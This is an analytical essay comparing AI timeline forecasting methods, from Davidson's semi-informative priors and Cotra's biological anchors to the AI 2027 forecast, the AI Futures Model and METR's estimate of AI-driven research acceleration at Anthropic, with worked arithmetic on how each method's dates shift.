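*N* affects the result more than any other input, but there is little evidence for its value. Davidson considered how long other ambitious technologies had taken when a serious scientific field was trying to build them, and how often technologies transform work and society. From this he estimated that the first-trial probability was between 1/1000 and 1/100. The formula implies an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 trials, so someone who chose 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance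 of arriving by about 2255.

If the yearly chance of building AGI started at 1/300, 64 years of failure are unsurprising, so they lower it only to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it is far away. Someone using his method who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

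### Counting years, researchers or compute

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1956. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI. He justified this with a version of the Jones equation, in which each 1% rise in the level of technology requires about the same percentage increase in total research. If the number of researchers grows by a steady percentage, each year contains the same number of trials.

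To choose the chance of success per trial, Davidson assumed that his 1/300 a year was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for research in the United States. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year. A year of AI research then counts as roughly 2.5 ordinary years, so the 64 failures become about 159 and the 16 years ahead become about 40. The formula gives

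40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%

which is about twice the earlier answer. It doesn't rise by the full factor of 2.5 because faster growth also means that more attempts have already failed.

Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. This requires a conversion rate between compute and research. He based one on an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a fixed result about five and a half times in seven years, a 44-fold reduction. The total amount of AI research had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

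The result depends on how much companies will spend. The chance of AGI by 2036 was about 7% if the largest training run cost $100 million by then, and about 13% if it cost $100 billion. Davidson raised his central estimate to 15%, mostly by giving half the weight to the idea that trials should be counted only from when a computer as powerful as a human brain became affordable. Under that assumption, there would be far fewer failures so far.

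| What counts as a trial | 1/1000 in the first year | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/100, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted the weights towards the versions that made 64 years without AGI least surprising. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by the end of 2036.

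Since then, compute has grown much faster than in his lower case. In that case, prices fall a hundredfold and spending reaches $100 million, so the largest training run in 2036 uses about 2,200 times as much compute as the largest in 2020. If training compute has kept growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, it rose 4,000- to 16,000-fold between 2020 and 2026.

Better inputs would not have improved the forecast much, though. If compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year until 2036, the same calculation from 2020 would give only about a 19% chance of AGI by then. The method doesn't take into account what AI can do, so a system that can do most of a programmer's job counts as a failed trial, just like one that can't finish a sentence. Davidson acknowledged that his method excludes evidence about how close AGI is and how fast researchers are approaching it. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term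 probabilities too high, because the best systems were then so far from AGI, but by now it probably makes them too low.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's guide to the method, objected to the method's basic structure, arguing that AI research has no clear first trial and that the chance of success on such a trial can't be used to estimate the chance on later ones. It does seem wrong to give researchers in 1960 and 2020 the same yearly chance of building AGI. If AGI needs several insights that build on each other, the chance should be close to zero until researchers have most of them.

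Davidson tested this by building models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of success started much lower than in his main model, but after a few decades the two were within a factor of 2. They converged because the step-by-step models contain no information about how many steps researchers have completed, so they allow for the possibility that only one remained by 2020. The test supports his method for a forecaster who has no idea how many insights are missing, but not for one who has good evidence that four of five are already in place.

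### Insights as a yearly discount on compute

Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) came closest to current forecasts. Cotra, then Davidson's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it.

Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra used guesses from biology. One was the computation a human brain does while a person grows up, and another was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The guesses ranged from about 10^24 operations to 10^52. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had used about 3 × 10^23.

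In Cotra's model, the gap then closes as chips become cheaper, companies spend more and algorithms improve. Cotra distinguished gradual improvements in algorithms from breakthroughs that make a previously impossible training run feasible. The model represents the gradual improvements as a steady fall in the compute required.

Cotra estimated the speed of that fall mainly from the same OpenAI study that Davidson later used. In that study, the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra chose a slower rate for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as image recognition, but not on transformative AI, because nobody has built it yet. Transformative AI may also need progress in several areas at once.

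Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's projections with later measurements. Cotra projected that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year, but Epoch AI's estimate is 3-fold. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the projected 3.6-fold. By these figures, most of the difference in effective compute growth comes from algorithms.

The table shows how much each correction matters. Alexander puts the gap in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude. The last column gives the time needed to close that gap at a constant rate, which is a simpler calculation than Cotra's full one.

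| Yearly growth | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting the rate of insight removes nine of the ten excess years. The biological guesses, which attracted most of the criticism, mattered much less. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible guess about the brain barely changes the result.

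In 2022 Cotra moved her own median estimate to 2040. John Crox later got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch AI's measurements into a 2023 successor to the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up research.

Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Alexander thinks the image-recognition study misled her because it measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements. Algorithms have improved faster at the frontier, as one would expect if some insights depend on scale.

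The model was also overconfident. It put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised it for using one fixed value for algorithmic efficiency instead of a range that changed over time. Allowing for some chance that algorithmic efficiency would triple each year would have given early dates a much higher probability.

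### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought that no choice of growth rate could make this kind of forecast work. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy, he argues that the date of AGI depends on the available hardware, on what people know about building minds, and on how much hardware AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot hardware growth but know almost nothing about how the requirement changes as knowledge grows.

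His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power by about 2010 and that strong AI would follow around the same time. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but strong AI did not follow because nobody then knew how to use that much computing power to build a mind. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec had already moved his date for strong AI to 2040 by 1999.

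Cotra's model includes a yearly fall in the requirement, but Yudkowsky considers this inadequate. He expects that three decades of intensive research would bring new paradigms, making the cost of training a huge network with 2020 methods irrelevant. He also thinks an estimate based on today's methods will usually be too high, because people rarely lose knowledge and so the cheapest known way to build AGI keeps getting cheaper.

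He illustrated this with mixture-of-experts models. He didn't expect them to work, but he was confident that something would. They did turn out to save compute, so his general prediction was right.

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the estimate, which was to find when one brute-force method of building AGI would become affordable. By then, someone will probably have used either that method or a cheaper one. The estimate doesn't assume that anyone will build AGI with the methods of 2020. It serves as a rough upper limit on the wait, so it is compatible with a new paradigm bringing AGI sooner.

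This is a good answer if the brute-force method would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a model with exactly GPT-3's design would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level, however large it became. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design was a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. Progress since then favours Karnofsky, because large networks descended from GPT-3 have kept improving as companies trained them with more compute. It isn't a clean test, since developers also changed the training methods.

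Karnofsky's reply supports an upper limit better than it supports a median. Cotra agreed that undiscovered methods that need less compute would tend to make her dates too late, but she thought other obstacles would tend to make them too early, so she treated her probabilities as a rough central estimate. Yudkowsky's objection applies to that step, because nobody had measured either effect and there was no particular reason to expect them to be equal.

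Alexander thinks no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has appeared. The closest candidate is the reasoning models that arrived in 2024, which he considers too small a change to have caused the error in Cotra's model. The arithmetic supports him, since at Cotra's assumed growth rate, a single insight that cut the compute requirement a thousandfold would bring AGI forward by only about five and a half years. To move the date from 2052 to 2030, one insight would have to cut the requirement more than a trillionfold.

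But a steady trend can add up to something just as large. Over the thirty years from 2020 to 2050, a 1.3-fold improvement each year cuts the requirement about 2,600-fold, while a 3-fold improvement each year cuts it about 200-trillion-fold. At the faster rate, the requirement for 2020's methods soon becomes almost irrelevant, as Yudkowsky argued, even if no single insight counts as a new paradigm. Cotra's smooth curve could have represented this, but she made it too shallow, and she had no way to learn the right slope from the model itself.

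### Five missing insights

Even a correct estimate of how often insights arrive can become wrong if each insight helps researchers find the next. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs five more insights and that researchers find them one at a time, averaging one every two years. At that rate, the expected wait is ten years.

Now suppose that each insight improves AI enough to raise the arrival rate of later insights by 25%. The first still takes two years on average, but the second takes 1.6, the third about 1.3, the fourth about 1.0 and the fifth about 0.8. The expected wait for all five falls from 10 years to about 6.7. None of the three methods accounts for this 3.3-year reduction, because in all three, the time it takes to find the last insight doesn't depend on how much the earlier ones improved AI's ability to do research.

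Leaving out the effect of each insight on the next matters more when AGI is further away. If ten insights are missing, including the speed-up cuts the expected wait from 20 years to about 9. The effect would also matter if insights became harder to find, since five would take about 16 years instead of 10 if each one made the next take 25% longer.

A real forecast would have to replace the fixed 25% with an estimate of how much AI contributes to research.

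## Forecasts in which the rate of insight depends on AI itself

Several forecasts since 2023 have replaced that fixed percentage with a simulation that moves forward in small time steps. At each step, it calculates how much AI adds to research and how much progress results, and the next step starts from the new level of capability. Forecasters run the simulation thousands of times with different inputs to get a spread of dates. There is little direct evidence on how AI capability affects research speed, and changes to that part of the models have moved their dates by years.

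### Davidson's compute-centric model and GATE

Like Cotra's model, Davidson's 2023 model starts by using the human brain to estimate how much effective compute AGI needs. It then divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. An important new input is the gap between the effective compute AI needs to do 20% of these tasks and the amount it needs to do all of them. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, a 10,000-fold gap would take four years to cross and a 100-fold gap would take two. The feedback loop shortens both times, because AI speeds up this research as it takes over more of the tasks.

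The AI Futures Project's model calculates total research effort from the share of tasks that AI can do and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers. It then uses a growth equation from the same family as the Jones equation to calculate how much this effort improves software efficiency. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives the effective compute for the next step. The model also covers hardware research and growing spending on compute. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* leaves these out to examine software progress after full automation more closely.

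With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, handles automation in much the same way and gives 2034 with its median settings. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that Davidson, like Cotra, greatly underestimated how fast algorithms were already improving. Davidson's model included the feedback loop, but the low estimate still skewed its forecast. With newer data, the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

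### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. A supporting document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI agent that codes 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company could run 30 copies of it for each of its engineers with 5% of its compute.

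The simpler of their methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon. The horizon at 80% success was then 15 minutes, and they estimated that it doubled every 4.5 months. Lifland's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten years of work, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. They also gave a 40–45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, even if AI didn't help with research. The table shows how long it would take to reach the required horizon under each assumption, without counting any such help.

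| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland gave more weight to a method that started with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The method then added time for each remaining obstacle, such as handling large codebases or working without quick feedback.

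Both methods then accounted for AI speeding up research before it could fully automate coding. Each simulation estimated how long the remaining work would take at the 2024 pace, then stepped through that work a day at a time. A progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress, rose as the work got done. In the forecasters' example, it starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. They assumed algorithms supplied half of AI progress and compute the other half, so a multiplier of 3 only doubled the overall pace.

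They meant the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially. With *f* for the fraction of the work already done, the intended formula was

multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × 75^*f*

but a bug in the code meant that the simulation used

multiplier = 1.1 × 7.7^*f*

The two formulas agree at the beginning and end but differ a lot in between. The last column below applies them to work that would take five years at the 2024 pace.

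| Formula | Multiplier halfway through | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1.0 | 60 months |
| Intended | 1.9 | 39 months |
| Used in the code | 3.1 | 31 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic reported the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had made their median about nine months too early.

### titotal's critique

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the forecast that objected, among other things, to the curve with ever shorter doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. This is why an 80-fold disagreement about the required horizon made a difference of only eight months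 in the table above. A Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal also showed how little the data could say about the shape of the curve. Two formulas with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's few data points about equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon, and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

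Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so doublings should eventually get easier. They accepted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. Without such a curve, they thought a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though still more than 10% likely. METR later found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is faster than the long-run trend, but a constant doubling time of three months would also fit this finding.

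In another test, titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, but by Jurkovic's own estimate, AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. titotal had in effect found the bug. Going back in time, the multiplier in the intended formula approaches 1 but stays above it, whereas the multiplier in the code falls below 1, which would mean that AI had once slowed research.

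The mistake mattered because so much of the forecast depended on early help from AI. When titotal removed this help from Lifland's original version of the RE-Bench method, the median date moved four years later.

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. They also accepted that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. titotal had shown that the step's dates were inconsistent with the time-horizon trend, and the step was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon paper. But they defended using judgement where data are missing and described the forecast as the "least bad" one available. That is a fair defence of publishing the forecast, but it doesn't make the exact dates any more reliable.

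Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025. The original version assumed that if AI doubled research productivity, software efficiency would grow twice as fast indefinitely, which ignores that ideas get harder to find. Correcting this made the time-horizon method's median 13 months later. Together with several smaller changes, the correction moved that median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the RE-Bench method's median from December 2028 to March 2030.

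### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which treats coding and the choice of experiments as separate skills. Each step of a simulation has four parts:

1. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The model divides human programmers and the compute for AI coding among the tasks as efficiently as possible, but work on one task can replace only a little of the work on another. It also allows for programmers getting in each other's way, so ten times as much coding labour counts as only about three times as much.
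2. Coding labour combines with experiment compute to determine how many experiments the company can run. The two are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87.
3. Effective compute also determines AI's research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and someone better than 99.9% of researchers has a taste of 3.7. AI replaces the people whose taste it exceeds, so the company's average rises slowly at first and much faster once AI is better than most of the staff.
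4. Taste multiplied by the number of experiments gives research effort, and the Jones equation turns this into algorithmic efficiency:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × taste × experiments

Multiplying *A* by training compute gives the effective compute for the next step.

In this model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only up to a limit. The forecasters are very unsure what that limit is, with a 90% interval from 2 to about 200 times. The table uses a limit of 20 times for illustration and keeps experiment compute fixed.

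| Increase in coding labour | Increase in experiments | Increase in research effort if taste also doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.5× | 3.0× |
| 100× | 2.1× | 4.3× |
| 1,000× | 2.9× | 5.9× |
| Unlimited | 20× | 40× |

Multiplying coding labour by a hundred roughly doubles research effort, and doubling research taste alone has about the same effect. Better taste gets more out of every experiment, so a shortage of chips doesn't limit its benefits in the same way as it limits those of extra coding labour.

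The simulations pass through two main milestones, the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In this model, AI reaches SAR once it can do all the coding and its taste matches that of the company's best researcher. Whether progress then keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips depends mostly on taste. If each doubling of effective compute brings *m* doublings of taste, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*m*−β), so that rate rises only if *m* is larger than β. This is the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with *m* in place of λ.

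With Lifland's settings, taste passes this test in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to a return to research, *r*, of about 0.8. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before (an *r* of about 2). In the newer model, growth in compute can still keep progress accelerating when taste alone would not.

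The forecasters adjust the model's results using their own judgment. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he moved his own estimate to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He put a 10% chance on a date before mid-2027 and another 10% on a date after 2085.

### Five years later without much new evidence

The new model moved the median for full coding automation about three to five years later, depending on whether the old model used the curve with shortening doublings. With that curve and median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five years roughly as follows.

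| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years later |
| Experiment compute included as a research input | 1 year later |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | 1 year later |
| New settings, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year later |

Only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift came directly from new data, because the horizon at 80% success had grown more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from changes in how the forecasters modelled AI-assisted research, including diminishing returns and the corrected bug. The date therefore moved mainly because the forecasters changed their view of how much a partly automated company gains from its AI, rather than because AI progress had been disappointing.

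In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project lists news articles about its forecasts, including one in the Guardian, that it says contained substantial errors. The five-year comparison also uses Lifland's settings. One of his colleagues, replying to a reader on the project's blog, said their own forecast had moved by about two years, from 2027 to 2029.

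### New ways to set the starting point

The model still needed an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. At first the forecasters inferred this from the time horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he had cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new estimate of four months per doubling. New data supported the faster doubling time, but the lower threshold was a judgement.

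A simpler model could give similar dates. In a February 2026 note on METR's website, Kwa described one with eight parameters, which predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

In August the forecasters added coding uplift and company revenue as ways to set the threshold. For uplift, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up factor minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Growing from 1 to 19 then takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but accept that they may have been subconsciously biased.

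The August version also corrected a case of double counting. The forecasters had previously calibrated the model as if people alone had produced the current rate of progress. This underestimated the growth in effective compute behind recent gains in the time horizon, so later gains looked too easy. The model then added AI's help to future progress as well, which made its dates too early. Another change required a training run before software improvements could take effect. The earlier version had let them compound immediately, which made very fast takeoffs more likely.

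### Keeping only the paths that reached 1.7

METR's November assessment of Anthropic gave the forecasters their first outside estimate of the quantity at the centre of the model. METR's central figure of 1.9 corresponds to a rise in Anthropic's yearly gain on the AECI from about 15 points to about 29, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts it. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. The AI-driven pace is therefore

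1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times the old one. Lifland and colleagues had given such a result very little chance. In forecasts less than three months old, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the group's, had put the probability of a pace of at least 1.7 in November at under 4%.

They had no time to rebuild the model, so they filtered its simulated paths. Each path has its own settings and gives an AI-driven pace for November 2026. They kept only the paths whose pace matched 1.7, and half of these reached SAR by February 2027.

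That date is so early because the surviving paths tend to be ones in which AI already has good taste. By the earlier conversion, an overall pace of 1.7 requires algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast as usual. With the illustrative numbers used for the coding table, coding labour alone would have to rise about 225-fold to achieve this, but a 15-fold rise would be enough if average taste also improved by half. In the median surviving path, AI matched a median researcher by September 2026, and the remaining distance to the best researcher is fairly short. Further automation also reduces the time needed to cover that distance.

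Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the SAR date later, even though it means AI was already helping in the spring, because it removed the steepest paths. Most paths that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May and had risen very steeply since. For example, on a path that goes from 1.1 to 1.7 in those six months, the gain above 1 doubles about every 2.1 months, while on a path that goes from 1.2 to 1.7 it doubles about every 3.3 months. If both trends continued, the pace would reach four times the old rate after another 4.5 months on the steeper path and after 7 months on the other.

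The forecasters compared the filtered model with several simpler methods.

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per ECI point keeps rising at the recent rate | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
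| Exponential trend in labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

They also used a toy model by Davidson. In this model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software progress can sustain its own acceleration, which would put SAR in 2027.

The taste extrapolation assumes that AI's growing help doesn't speed up progress any further, and it still predicts SAR in 2027. The 2027 dates therefore don't depend entirely on the feedback loop, because the recent pace is enough if it continues. But the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Most of them use figures from Anthropic, and the taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. An unusually good year at one company would make several of the forecast dates too early at once.

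### What filtering can't repair

Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from an observation if one of the simulated paths is roughly right. It reweights the paths but can't add one that the model couldn't produce. If something outside the model caused the speed-up at Anthropic, the filter will keep whichever settings happen to produce a similar speed-up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests extra experiment compute as one such cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its public report doesn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth in experiment compute, with nothing else changed, makes progress 1.24 times as fast.

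This would not change the filter much by itself. Subtracting 0.24 from METR's 0.9 leaves 0.66, so AI's contribution would still be close to 1.7 if it caused all the rest. Tadepalli's stronger evidence is a survey in which OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to use its best AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a labour speed-up of about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace by only 10–12%.

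The survey understates AI's total contribution, because people using GPT-5.2 also get help from AI. Even if both of Tadepalli's figures were right, together they would explain a pace of only about 1.4, near the bottom of METR's range. So his argument works best if the true acceleration was smaller than METR's central estimate. If extra experiment compute caused much of the acceleration, the effect may not last, because a company has a limited number of chips it can move from other work to experiments.

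The filter also keeps the correlations that the forecasters built into the inputs. They linked the settings that make coding ability improve quickly with those that make research taste improve quickly, so paths that speed up early usually also accelerate more after full automation. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't sure this link between short timelines and fast takeoffs was correct. If it is wrong, observing 1.7 is weaker evidence about what happens after SAR than the filtered paths suggest.

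An observation that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the AI Futures Model's structure, and that a speed-up this large had a 4% chance under that model and a 20% chance under some better one. The forecaster's confidence should then fall from 80% to about 44%. Filtering leaves out this update because it takes the structure as given. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong, but their analysis was highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

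The February date also depends on 1.7 being right. If AI's share of the acceleration is 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI-driven pace of about 1.2 to 2.6. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that small changes in acceleration can move the date a great deal. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

A single number for research speed can't test the model's later stages either. The AI Futures Project describes the step from research ability to general ability as very rough. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines often expect a delay at this step, because AI may lack training data for work outside AI research. Filtering on METR's estimate gives them no reason to change that view.

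### Breakthroughs in smooth models

In all these models, algorithmic efficiency rises smoothly along each simulated path. Past breakthroughs such as the transformer affect the results only through the growth rates and trends that the forecasters use as inputs. Paths differ because their settings differ, and no path includes a chance discovery in a particular year. The spread of dates therefore leaves out the uncertainty from chance discoveries, which is large if most progress comes from a few big insights.

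The forecasters have sometimes treated a jump as noise. Coding uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The August update lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was above Anthropic's long-term ECI trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues. The 4.2 doublings in his forecast take about 8 months with a two-month doubling time, 15 with 3.5 months and 21 with five. The August correction was right if Mythos was a temporary deviation from the trend, but it removed real evidence of faster progress if the change of pace was lasting.

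In December 2025, Kokotajlo raised the possibility of including a yearly chance that new paradigms change the slope of the time-horizon trend. The AI Futures Model has no such feature. Adding it would require estimates of how often breakthroughs happen and how much they change the pace, and there are only a handful of historical examples.

It would also require a change to the Jones equation. In its usual form, a sudden rise in *A* makes the next improvement harder to find, just as if researchers had reached the same level through years of ordinary work. That suits a lucky discovery of something they would have found later anyway, but not a breakthrough that makes research easier for a while, as reinforcement learning for reasoning may have done. The models can't represent that kind of breakthrough. If one happened at Anthropic in 2025, the filter would have attributed some of its effect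 to better research taste, which in the model keeps improving after the easy gains from a breakthrough have run out.

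## How forecasters revise their dates after a breakthrough

Forecasting models that assume smooth progress don't account for sudden discoveries, so forecasters have to decide for themselves how to respond when a new AI model beats the trend. The result may reflect noise or selective reporting of benchmarks. It may be a one-off jump, after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher level. Or it may mark a lasting change in the rate of progress.

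### What a score above the trend does to the date

Suppose capability has been rising by 15 points a year on some index, and a milestone is 45 points above the trend line's current level, so the wait is three years. A new model then scores 6 points above the line. For each explanation, the table shows the wait and the score to expect from another model in six months, measured from the line's current level.

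| Explanation | Milestone 45 points away | Milestone 90 points away | Score in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 7.5 |
| One-off jump | 2.6 years | 5.6 years | 13.5 |
| Jump, then twice the old slope | 1.3 years | 2.8 years | 21 |

The jump alone brings either milestone forward by about five months. If the slope also doubles, the nearer milestone arrives 20 months earlier in total and the further one more than three years earlier. Whether the slope also doubles therefore matters most to people who think the milestone is a long way off.

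Scores from more models help distinguish the three explanations, but slowly. After two months, the scores expected under a jump and a doubled slope differ by only 2.5 points, and the 95% interval for a single score can easily extend 4 points in each direction. In the meantime, a forecaster can spread probability over all three explanations. Someone who gives noise 30%, a jump 50% and a doubled slope 20% would have a median forecast of 2.6 years until the nearer milestone, with a one in five chance that it takes only 1.3 years.

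### Reasoning models in 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up when reasoning models appeared. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. One of the eight used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models.

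A flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to the earlier models, checked its predictions for the following six months, added the next model and repeated the process. It also checked whether dropping a few observations would change which curve performed best.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly accelerated, and the separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on each measure, several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could say that progress had sped up, but not exactly how fast it now was.

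WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its scores best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

The time horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to three or four. *METR Time Horizons* calculates the lasting effect if that faster pace continued for only two years. At 3.5 months per doubling, the horizon would double nearly seven times in two years instead of about three and a half. It would end up roughly ten times as long as it would have been at the old rate, a gain worth two extra years of progress at that rate. Even a temporary speedup therefore has a lasting effect, which grows the longer the speedup continues.

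One commenter saw signs of this in the horizon at 80% success, which seemed to return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model, though from a higher level. The 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown. The trend is hard to measure partly because METR (2026) has relatively few tasks hard enough for the newest models. In a separate note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warned that reasonable people could extend the trend to month-long tasks in quite different ways. Most human projects of that length involve working with others, but METR's tasks do not.

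### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company's earlier models lay close to a straight line on the AECI, and Mythos Preview scored nearly 6 points above that line. In the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, Anthropic fitted one line to the models before a chosen break and another to those after it. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which of three breaks Anthropic used.

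*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the jump, takes its title from the highest ratio of new to old growth rates. If the break comes at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, so two months bring about 8.6 months of progress at the old rate. The scores on Anthropic's graph show a gain of about 8 points, which is only about six months of progress at that rate. The ratio also depends heavily on release dates, because the trend line after the break covers little more than the step from one model to the next. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, that line's slope would have been about 45 points a year.

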